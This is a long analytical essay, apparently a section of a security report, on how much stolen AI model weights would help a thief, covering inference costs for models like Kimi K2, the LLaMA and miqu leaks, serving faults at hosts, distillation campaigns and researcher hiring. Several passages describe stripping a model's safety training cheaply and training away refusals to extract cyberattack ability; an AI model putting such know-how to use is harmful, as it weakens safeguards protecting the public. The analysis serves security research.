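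Running a model doesn't require its training data or recipe, and even open-weight developers often keep them back. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about what data Mistral used for the main stage of training Mistral Large 3. Moonshot described its methods for Kimi K2, down to the step sizes at each stage, but did not publish the 15.5 trillion tokens of text. It had also built descriptions of more than 20,000 imaginary tools for the model to practice with, and a system that could run over 10,000 isolated test computers at once. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, comes with the weights, training settings, data mixtures and code for a much smaller model, which has 16 billion parameters, about a sixty-fifth as many as Kimi K2. Anyone can therefore study a complete recipe, though it may lack the algorithmic insights needed at a larger scale.

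### Memory and computation for a trillion parameters

Kimi K2 is a convenient example because Moonshot published the necessary figures. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights take up 1,040 gigabytes. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, gives the memory of NVIDIA's H200 chip as 141 gigabytes. The weights would fill 7.4 of these chips, so they just fit on the eight in one server, leaving 88 gigabytes for the model's record of the text it is processing and other working data. NVIDIA's H800 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them would hold only the weights. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* gives 16 as the minimum for texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

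Developers can reduce these numbers by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte each, a trillion parameters take about 500 gigabytes, or somewhat more in practice because some parts usually stay at full precision. Discoverer lists 594 gigabytes for a later version, Kimi K2.6, and says it needs about 640 gigabytes of chip memory. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a setup with four newer B200 chips that gives each user about 50 tokens a second. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* specifies eight H200s for another half-byte version, with room for 256,000 tokens of text. Even Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, fits on a single server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, though vLLM says it barely fits.

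All the weights have to be in memory, even though the model uses only a small part of them for each token, because the next token may need a different part. Each layer of Kimi K2 except the first has 384 sections called experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. Together with the parts that every token passes through, this makes 32.6 billion active parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a smaller model, Mixtral, which takes as much memory as an ordinary model of 47 billion parameters but only as much computation as one of 13 billion.

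Running a model takes less computation than training it, and the difference can be estimated from the number of tokens involved. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so generating *T* tokens with *N* active parameters takes about 2*NT* operations. Training repeats this calculation for every token of data, then uses about twice as many operations again to work out how to adjust the weights, so training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. The ratio of running to training computation is therefore about 2*NT*/(6*ND*), or *T*/(3*D*).

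For Kimi K2, *N* is 32.6 billion and *D* is 15.5 trillion, so training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating a million tokens, several long books' worth, takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or one part in 46 million of the training total. Generation matches training only when *T* reaches 3*D*, or 46.5 trillion tokens. One user receiving 50 tokens a second would need almost 30,000 years to generate that many. For DeepSeek-V4, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data, generation matches training at 99 trillion tokens. Model size cancels out of the ratio, so a larger model takes more computation to run, but the ratio stays the same for a given amount of training data and output.

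The estimate leaves out several sources of computation, some of them large. It counts only the tokens that the model writes in *T*, but the model must also process every token that it reads. It also leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. Moonshot calculated that giving Kimi K2 twice as many attention heads, the parts that do this work, would have added 83 percent to the computation needed to run it on 128,000 tokens. If doubling the heads doubles this work, it must already have been about 83 percent of the total. For very long texts, the computation per token may therefore be several times 2*N*.

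The number of operations is also a poor guide to how many chips someone needs, or for how long. In one test in vLLM's guide to Kimi K2, 16 H800s handled one request at a time and wrote about 31 tokens a second. Counting the tokens they read, that is about six trillion operations a second, and any one of the chips could have done over a hundred times as many. The chips spend most of their time fetching weights from memory and waiting for each other. They work far more efficiently when they serve many users at once, because each fetch is then shared among them. In a test with 16 simultaneous requests, 16 H200s wrote 255 tokens a second, and adding one option to the command raised this to 339. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes using 128 H200s so that each expert would have enough tokens to work on. Moonshot recommends at least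 64 chips for K3, eight times the minimum. A thief with one server and a few users would get the same answers as a large company but pay much more for each.

The figure for training is also too low. It covers only the first stage of one successful run and leaves out failed attempts, small experiments and the later training with rewards. Training also takes more memory. Moonshot needed about 6 terabytes, spread over 256 chips, for Kimi K2's weights and the running totals of adjustments to them. These omitted requirements make the finished weights more valuable to a thief than the ratio suggests, while those omitted earlier make the weights more expensive to use.

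### Nevo's account, two years later

*Securing AI Model Weights*, an early and influential 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo, lists "only two prerequisites" for misusing a stolen model: computing power for inference, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo added that the thief would need some understanding of machine learning, but called all these needs "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. The thief would save hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, and probably much more in talent and infrastructure. The thief would also escape the company's monitoring and could train away the model's refusals.

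The study's list was already incomplete in 2024 because it left out the tokenizer, the serving software and the message formats. The omissions hardly change the conclusion, since a skilled team could find or rebuild these parts for a tiny fraction of what training costs, especially if the model's design resembled an open one.

Nevo's estimated cost of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, has held up fairly well. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists a price of $2.10 for an open-weight model released in October 2026. These companies keep their chips busy with many customers, so a thief's costs might be higher.

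The number of tokens has changed much more. In 2024 people mostly asked a model a question and read the answer. Models now work as agents, using tools and checking their own results for hours or days. Moonshot describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small computer chip and tested it in simulation. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 runs at about 33 tokens a second and that putting it through one set of benchmarks cost $2,437. At that speed, an agent writing nonstop for 48 hours would produce 5.7 million tokens, which would cost $85 at Moonshot's prices.

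Input can cost more than output because the model needs the whole history of the task again each time an agent gets a result from a tool. If an agent uses a tool 1,000 times and the history averages 300,000 tokens, the input totals 300 million tokens. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for text its servers have a saved record of and $3 for text they must process again, so the input would cost between $90 and $900. Its servers find a saved record for more than 90 percent of the input in coding work. In vLLM, the reuse of saved records is off by default for K3 because the developers are still changing it, so someone who ran the model without knowing about that option could pay up to ten times as much for input.

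Even so, a long and difficult task costs hundreds of dollars, perhaps a few thousand on inefficient equipment. Nevo was most worried about someone who would use a stolen model "to do something terrible", and for that purpose computing power is still a small obstacle. Agents may have increased this danger, since the thief can leave more of the work to the model.

A country or company that wants to use a stolen model throughout an economy would need more than the "negligible" computing power Nevo described. Ten thousand agents, a modest number for a large economy, would produce about 43 billion tokens a day if each wrote 50 tokens a second. If they ran on a model like Kimi K2, they would take about three years to use as many operations as its training did, and possibly less than one year if they worked with very long texts. The user would need many chips for as long as the agents ran, and people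 who could make the serving software efficient. The theft would save it the cost of training, which may be less than the cost of running the model.

Nevo also thought that stolen weights might put a thief years ahead. That estimate now looks too high for anyone who can run open-weight models. DeepSeek estimated that its open-weight V4 was about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests, and Moonshot ranked K3 behind just two of them, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Both companies were judging their own products, and a few months may matter a lot if the newer model has a dangerous ability that the older ones lack. But a thief who can download a nearly equal model for free gains much less from stealing one than a thief could have expected in 2024.

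## What outsiders managed to do with released and leaked weights

An actual theft would be the best evidence about stolen weights, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented one as of December 2025. Developers have published the weights of many large models, and a few others have leaked. These cases show what people can do with weights they did not train, although most of these people had more help than a thief would.

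### The public record of thefts

Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, had two break-ins in October 2026. In November it confirmed that the first had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights. There is no public evidence that the intruders took a complete model or got one to run, and no leading developer has confirmed losing the weights of a finished model.

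Victims may not know at first what they have lost. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) points out that Fireworks' original notice reported no sign that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. The company corrected this a month later. Thieves also have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened.

The intruders at Fireworks may have wanted to resell access to models rather than steal weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company linked the attacks to LLMjacking, in which thieves steal the digital keys to an organization's AI account and resell the access. The victim pays for the computing, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day. Stolen access lets someone use a model without having their own chips and serving software, but the provider can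 cut it off once somebody notices.

### Two leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, on a laptop. Within days hobbyists were running that version, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card.

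Adapting the model was almost as quick. On March 13 a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The group used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 training examples for less than $500. The training took three hours on eight rented chips and cost less than $100. As academics, they could get the weights from Meta legitimately, so their work is evidence about the cost of adapting a model more than about the leak.

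LLaMA was an easy case because Meta had published the code for running it and a paper on its design. A second leak was more like a theft. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People ran and tested it for days while arguing over who had made it. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old Mistral model. The users had no documentation from Mistral, but they hardly needed any, because Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 and the leaked file was already in the format that llama.cpp used.

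Both models were small enough for enthusiasts to run at home. Neither leak shows how outsiders would manage with a trillion-parameter model or an unfamiliar design.

### How quickly companies served the largest open models

Open-weight releases provide evidence about much larger models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Independent companies, known as hosts, run many of these models for paying customers.

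Hosts quickly offered Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, according to *Born To Be Agentic*. One of them was Groq, which designs its own chips. Moonshot released a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, on November 6, 2025, and by November 15 Moonshot had tested copies from 11 independent hosts. When Kimi K2.5 appeared in January 2026, Fireworks announced it at about the same time as Moonshot. Plushcap lists a Fireworks blog post from two weeks later whose title, "The Benchmark Gap: What It Takes to Ship Kimi K2.5", suggests that there was more work to do after making the model available.

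These hosts had a head start, because the later versions of K2 resembled the first and developers sometimes help with the serving software in advance, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3. Hosts are also specialists. Fireworks has 304 employees and $1.8 billion in funding, according to a profile by an investment firm's research arm (Bordeaux, 2026). But it serves more than 10,000 customers, and someone with one server and a few users would not need most of its staff.

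An organization that doesn't sell computing to thousands of customers can also run a large model. After intruders broke into Hugging Face in 2026, its staff used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on the company's own machines to analyze the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this also kept all of the attackers' data inside the company. Hugging Face has far more expertise with models than most companies, but it got the model working during an emergency, in time to be useful.

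### The same weights on different hosts

Identical copies of a model can perform differently on different hosts. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Within about ten days, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had tested each host's copy 32 times on the same 30-question mathematics competition. The typical score was 28 on most hosts, 25 on Amazon, 24 on Microsoft, and 11 on CompactifAI, a service that specializes in compressed models.

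Microsoft's engineers found that they were using an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even when the user had asked for high. They fixed the problem within days. It would have been easy to miss without other hosts to compare with, because 24 out of 30 looks respectable.

Moonshot had a similar problem with Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that the model's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. Moonshot therefore began testing hosts itself. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends each host 4,000 requests and records whether the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, when Moonshot's own copy does. It also checks that each tool call has the right form, since a program can't act on a malformed one.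 The table gives the percentage of tool calls in the right form for every host that Moonshot tested on both versions of the model in November 2025, and for the two main public serving programs.

| Copy of the model | Kimi K2, September 2025 version | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 100 | 100 |
| Fireworks | 100 | 100 |
| InfiniAI | 100 | 99.9 |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8 | 99.0 |
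| NovitaAI | 100 | 96.5 |
| DeepInfra | 100 | 86.9 |
| Chutes | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| vLLM | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| SGLang | 73.1 | 95.5 |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4 | 95.7 |
| Together | 72.0 | 84.6 |

Several independent hosts matched Moonshot, so the company that trained the model was not the only one with the necessary skill. But success with one version did not guarantee success with the next, as DeepInfra went from a perfect score on the older version to 86.9 percent on the newer one. AtlasCloud scored within a point of SGLang on both versions, which would make sense if it ran the public program with few or no changes.

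Moonshot also measured how well each host's copy agreed with Moonshot's own service about when to use a tool, using a score that combines missed requests with unnecessary ones. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the host's tool requests that Moonshot's service also made, and *R* is the share of Moonshot's requests that the host also made. On the September version, Moonshot's service scored only 84 percent against itself, because the software picks each word partly at random. Groq's copy put every tool request in the right form but scored 69.5 percent. The copy on Nebius, another host, scored 50.6 percent and asked for a tool only 644 times, about half as often as Moonshot's.

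Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2 in competition with these hosts, so it benefits from a test that shows their copies to be worse. But vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports the same problem. A programmer ran Moonshot's test on the September version and at first got only 218 valid tool requests, compared with nearly 1,300 from Moonshot's service.

The programmer found three causes. vLLM was leaving out the marker that shows where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. For security, vLLM passed on only the settings that a model's files declared, and Moonshot's files did not declare the one that adds this marker. vLLM also converted empty messages into a format that Moonshot's template could not handle, which put scraps of code into the model's input.

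The third cause was harder for an outsider to discover. If the label on any earlier tool request departs from a certain pattern, Kimi K2 may write faulty labels itself. Moonshot's service avoided this by renaming any unusual labels before the model received them. Neither the weights nor the model's answers would have revealed this step, and the programmer learned of it from Moonshot's engineers. This resembles what Collins called mismatched salience, since Moonshot had no reason to mention a step its own system did automatically until someone else had trouble without it.

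After Moonshot corrected its files, valid requests rose to 1,007 out of 1,325. Agreement with Moonshot's service reached 83.6 percent, almost exactly the service's rate of agreement with itself. This suggests that vLLM was now running the model properly and that the remaining gap came from the surrounding software. Most of the errors left seem to have been requests for tools the user had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents such requests, and vLLM had no equivalent yet.

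Hosts were still making mistakes in 2026. Moonshot published a broader set of six tests after releasing Kimi K2.6. AIToolly's *Kimi Open-Sources Vendor Verifier to Ensure Accuracy Across AI Inference Providers* (2026) reports that Moonshot had traced odd benchmark results to wrong settings for choosing each word and to hosts running the model differently than intended. Not every such difference reflects a lack of skill, because customers often choose a host for its price or speed, and a host may knowingly accept slightly worse answers to compete on these.

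### Faults on a developer's own servers

Companies that train their own models also have trouble running them. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and has to get equivalent results from all of them.

The first fault began on August 5, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 raised that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. The second fault, on servers with Google's chips, occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

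The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the servers with Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler fault. The engineers had relied on the workaround without knowing everything it did, much as the makers of Fogbank may have relied on an impurity.

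Anthropic's routine tests did not catch the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users complained, but the three faults produced different symptoms on different chips, so the reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic had fixed most of the problems by mid-September, about six weeks after the first fault began.

Anthropic had the original engineers, all the documents and millions of users to report problems. A thief would have none of these and might take much longer to find a subtle fault. But most of Claude's answers were unaffected throughout, and some of the trouble came from running a constantly changing service on three kinds of chips. Someone who installed one model on one kind of chip and did not change it would avoid much of that trouble.

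### What it costs to adapt a released model

Small changes to an existing model are cheap. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with under $200 of computing. Meta had spent many thousands of times as much training the model.

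Adaptation of this kind brings out abilities the model already has, but may not add ones the original training left out. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. OpenAI was testing its own model, which it wanted to release, and a more determined group might have got further. A thief who takes a stronger model also starts with more abilities to bring out.

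Making a model much better at something can take far more computing. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its model Composer 2 on an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Lee Robinson, one of Cursor's executives, about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model went into the original and the rest into Cursor's own training, so Cursor used about three times as much computing to adapt the model as Moonshot had used to make it. Cursor also had a great deal of data from programmers using its product, which a thief could not easily get.

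The staff needed also vary. A few academics made Alpaca, but they already knew how to train models. Companies that host models now sell much of this skill as a service. When Fireworks announced Kimi K2.5, it advertised a way for customers to retrain the whole model without setting up the training software themselves. Someone with stolen weights could hardly upload them to such a company and would have to do the work privately.

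### What a thief would have to do without

The programmer who repaired vLLM's handling of Kimi K2 could inspect public files, run Moonshot's published test and ask Moonshot's engineers questions, but his repaired version still did not match Moonshot's own service. Someone working with a stolen model could not expect help from its developer, which would be trying to stop him.

A thief who compared his copy with the developer's public service would see that something was wrong, though often not what, and sending thousands of unusual requests might attract attention. He would also have few other users to learn from. Microsoft learned of its mistake because Artificial Analysis had publicly tested a dozen hosts, and Anthropic relied on customer complaints.

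Unfamiliar chips are probably a smaller obstacle than they seem. Anthropic uses three kinds, which shows that a model isn't tied to any one company's chips. Groq served Kimi K2 on chips of its own design soon after the release, although its copy later did poorly on one of Moonshot's measures. A thief would normally move the model to chips his engineers already knew. The work would take longer if the developer had designed the model around its own hardware and the thief had only the weights. But an intruder who can copy weights from a working server may also be able to copy the serving software.

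A state would also have better engineers than most people in these examples. Engineers at companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek already have the right experience, and anyone can use the public serving software. Like the East German sectors closest to the West, a government with a strong AI industry would be well placed to use what it stole. Its engineers would probably get a rough copy of a conventional model running within days. Making the copy reliable might take weeks or months, judging by the Kimi K2 tests, and an unusual design could take longer.

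How much this delay matters depends on what the thief wants. Suppose a copy puts 76 percent of its tool requests in the right form, as vLLM did after the repairs, and the thief's software tries again after each failure. If the failures are independent, a valid request takes about 1.3 attempts on average (1/0.76), so the copy is slower and more expensive to run but still usable. The failures may not be independent, because a mistake in the model's input can spoil every attempt at the same step. In that case, an agent that works for hours would often get stuck, but someone who only wanted answers to questions might never notice the fault.

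## Whether stolen weights help a thief build the next model

A thief with a working copy of a model has the result of its makers' last round of research, but its makers are already working on the next one. Similarly, the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines without training could use what they had but had trouble moving on to better methods. To move beyond the stolen model, a thief could study the weights for clues to how the makers trained them, train a new model on the stolen one's answers, hire people who already know the work, or use the stolen model to do the research.

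### What the weights reveal about their training

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their study of algorithmic insights mainly on a workshop that RAND held in May 2025. Twenty experts in AI research and security took part, half in person. They judged which kinds of theft would be feasible for five levels of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a leading state spending up to $1 billion on one operation. The researchers turned these judgments into scores, compared the scores with how well various defenses should work, and followed up with interviews and a literature search.

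The result was a list of 44 kinds of theft. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, largely because someone can reveal an insight by talking or leave it visible on a screen. Participants said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training system is harder to steal, since it may take tens of thousands of lines of code. The experts worried most about employees who reveal too much in conversations and conference talks.

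These are judgments of what attackers could do and do not count actual attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also did not measure how much of an insight its holders could write down, and several of their examples are secrets rather than skills. An idea that can be explained in a phone call is at most what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, and a thief who found the right document would have it too.

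Someone who takes only the weights gets less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say in a footnote that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects a thief to learn the model's architecture "but not much else". Banerjee describes the essay as hastily written, but its claim can be checked against Kimi K3, whose makers have described how they built it.

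In July 2026 Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot AI's enterprise business, credited K3's performance to three techniques. The first is a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the text before it. The usual form does about a hundred times as much work on a text ten times as long, but Huang said that with the new one, training cost rises only tenfold. The second technique changes how the model's layers pass information to each other. The third is a new optimizer, the rule that turns errors during training into adjustments to the weights.

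A thief who stole K3's weights before its release could have found the new attention mechanism and the new connections between layers, because both have their own tables of numbers in the weight file. The thief would have found little or no sign of the optimizer, because the file doesn't include the rule used to update the weights during training.

By Moonshot AI's own figures, architectural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, and the optimizer achieved with 20 trillion tokens of training data what would otherwise have taken 40 trillion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the architectural changes would equal more than ten months of ordinary progress, and the optimizer would add another eight if it really halves the computing needed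 for training. Banerjee is right that the weights mainly reveal the architecture, but the architecture may be very valuable to a thief.

A thief would still not know which features mattered, much as the laser builders could not tell which of their instructions to ignore. The weights reflect all of the makers' choices, including those that hurt the model or made no difference. To find out which features helped, the thief would have to train models with and without each one, as the makers presumably did.

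The research behind a model can cost far more than the training run that produced its weights. DeepSeek said the final run for its model V3 cost $5.6 million, but noted that this left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, about 90 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the cost of the research, because the hardware had other uses and would outlast the project. But a thief who took V3's weights would have had the result of the $5.6 million run without any record of what DeepSeek had tried and rejected.

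Banerjee allows that a developer might have trained a model on internal company documents, in which case a thief could ask it about the company's methods. One reader replied that current models can't describe the insights behind their own training, and doubted that developers train models on such documents. Laboratories do give internal AI assistants access to their code, but the weights don't necessarily contain what an assistant looks up, and a thief who copied only the weights would not get the files themselves. Banerjee also points out that an intruder who can steal weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets. Thieves who have only the weights may therefore be rare.

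### Distillation as a test

Chinese companies have allegedly distilled American models on a large scale. They had only the models' answers, so their results are a rough test of how much of a model's ability can be passed to another model without the training recipe.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a stronger model's answers. A developer can train a weaker model on the stronger model's examples or on its reasoning steps. The developer can also have the stronger model remove errors and junk from existing data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems so that the weaker model learns which approaches work. Grading comes closest to borrowing an expert's judgment. A sum is easy to check, but it takes a very capable grader to tell whether a large program still does everything it should after being translated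 into another programming language.

A thief with the weights could do all of this better than a customer. American developers hide much of their models' reasoning and close suspicious accounts, but they couldn't do either to a stolen copy. A customer also sees only the word the model picked, while the thief can see the probability it gave every possible word. If *p*ᵢ is the stolen model's probability for word *i* and *q*ᵢ is the new model's, training can reduce the sum of *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) over all the words, which reaches zero only when the two models agree. If the stolen model gives "river" 70 percent, "stream" 25 percent and "road" almost nothing, a customer who receives "river" learns only that it is a good choice, but the thief's new model also learns that "stream" would do and "road" would not.

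Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by CNAS, estimates that these exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Split evenly, that is 50 to 133 billion for each company, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek's R1 is thought to have learned from. But 400 billion tokens is only 2.6 percent of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used for pretraining, the first stage of Kimi K2's training. On these figures, distillation could have contributed a great deal to the later refinement of the companies' models but could not have replaced pretraining. The companies may, however, have taken much more without anyone noticing.

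Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic had named, of industrial-scale distillation and called it the core of their strategy. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because the figure left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

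At least one of the agencies' lists contains an error. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025, months after R1 and V3 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the mistake is a reason for caution about the other details.

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026). Four of the companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not immediately respond to reporters. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports how Moonshot employee Randy Xian had responded when American officials made the accusation about K3 in July. He wrote that Fable 5 had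 gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and sarcastically concluded that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

The interval may have been somewhat longer, since Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) dates Fable 5 to June. A few weeks would be far too short to train K3 from scratch, but perhaps long enough to refine a nearly finished model on Fable 5's answers. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

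Moonshot's Huang also denied that K3 was a distilled copy. Stronger support came from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of K3's weights but conceded that distillation could not explain the model's performance. Ball had little reason to give Moonshot credit, since he works for a competitor that has accused Chinese companies of distillation.

Whatever its sources, K3 came close to the best American models at some tasks but not others. According to Axios, it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of writing the visible parts of websites. British and American government testers then gave it [ExploitBench], a set of 41 tasks in turning known software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The testers warned in NIST's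 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3's rating was less certain than other models' because it came from this one test.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain the weak result. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests for working attacks, since their answers would then contain few examples to learn from. Someone with stolen weights could train away the refusals and then distill the ability to write such attacks too.

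The gap did not last long in any case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June at breaking into three simulated computer networks. Neither model succeeded on the hardest network.

As CNAS acknowledges, these results can't show how much distillation contributed, because the accused companies also do a lot of their own research. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models tend to do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. This may be because distillation passes on some abilities more easily than others, or because developers with limited chips concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

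CNAS argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if they gained nothing from it. That seems right, but we can't infer from it whether distillation saved them a month or a year.

K3's result on websites shows that a follower can pass the leader in a particular skill, so the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, overstated the case when he said that because Chinese companies distill American models "they can never get ahead of us". But a model that only imitates another's answers has little to learn once it matches them. To go further, a company needs new data, new methods or better ways of grading, and the companies that came closest to the American models had their own researchers working on all of these.

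### What people take with them

Researchers who change jobs take with them some of the knowledge that the weights and the answers leave out. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Departing employees may not take documents or trade secrets, but they keep their experience. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could gain insights from former employees.

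Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same study's example of a valuable insight, shows how much researchers move between companies. The 2017 paper the study cites for the technique had six authors, from OpenAI and DeepMind, and three of them, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jan Leike, later worked at Anthropic. Amodei and Brown were among those who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Brown had been the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. By December 2021 Anthropic had described a language model of its own with 52 billion parameters. Elon Musk's xAI drew its first team from several leading laboratories and released a model in November 2023, four months after announcing itself.

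Both companies started quickly without stolen weights, but they had a great deal of money, and OpenAI had published much of what it knew about GPT-3. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers working largely from published research, released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. The former OpenAI staff built a larger model sooner, but EleutherAI was not far behind, so experience at OpenAI cannot have been essential for work at that level.

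DeepSeek is a stronger counterexample because its models came much closer to the best of their day. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work. Like the Soviet physicists before the war, they learned mostly by doing their own research and reading other people's. Distillation may also have helped, if the American agencies are right, but it would not have taught them how to keep a training run stable.

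The pay AI companies offer researchers suggests that they value something papers don't contain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers may be meant to hire general talent or weaken a competitor as much as to gain knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. But Meta already had large models, thousands of engineers and free access to published research, and it would have had less reason to offer so much if those had been enough.

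A recruit from the laboratory might make stolen weights more useful to a thief, because the recruit could explain which features of the architecture mattered and which the makers had kept only from habit. A government that can't openly hire from the laboratory it robs would find recruiting harder than Meta did, but it could pay a current employee to answer questions.

### A stolen model as a researcher

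A stolen model can also help design its successor by writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. None of the older cases offers a parallel, since a stolen bomber could not do design work for Tupolev's engineers. If the model does this work as well as its makers, the thief no longer needs their skill.

OpenAI has published figures on how near this is. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

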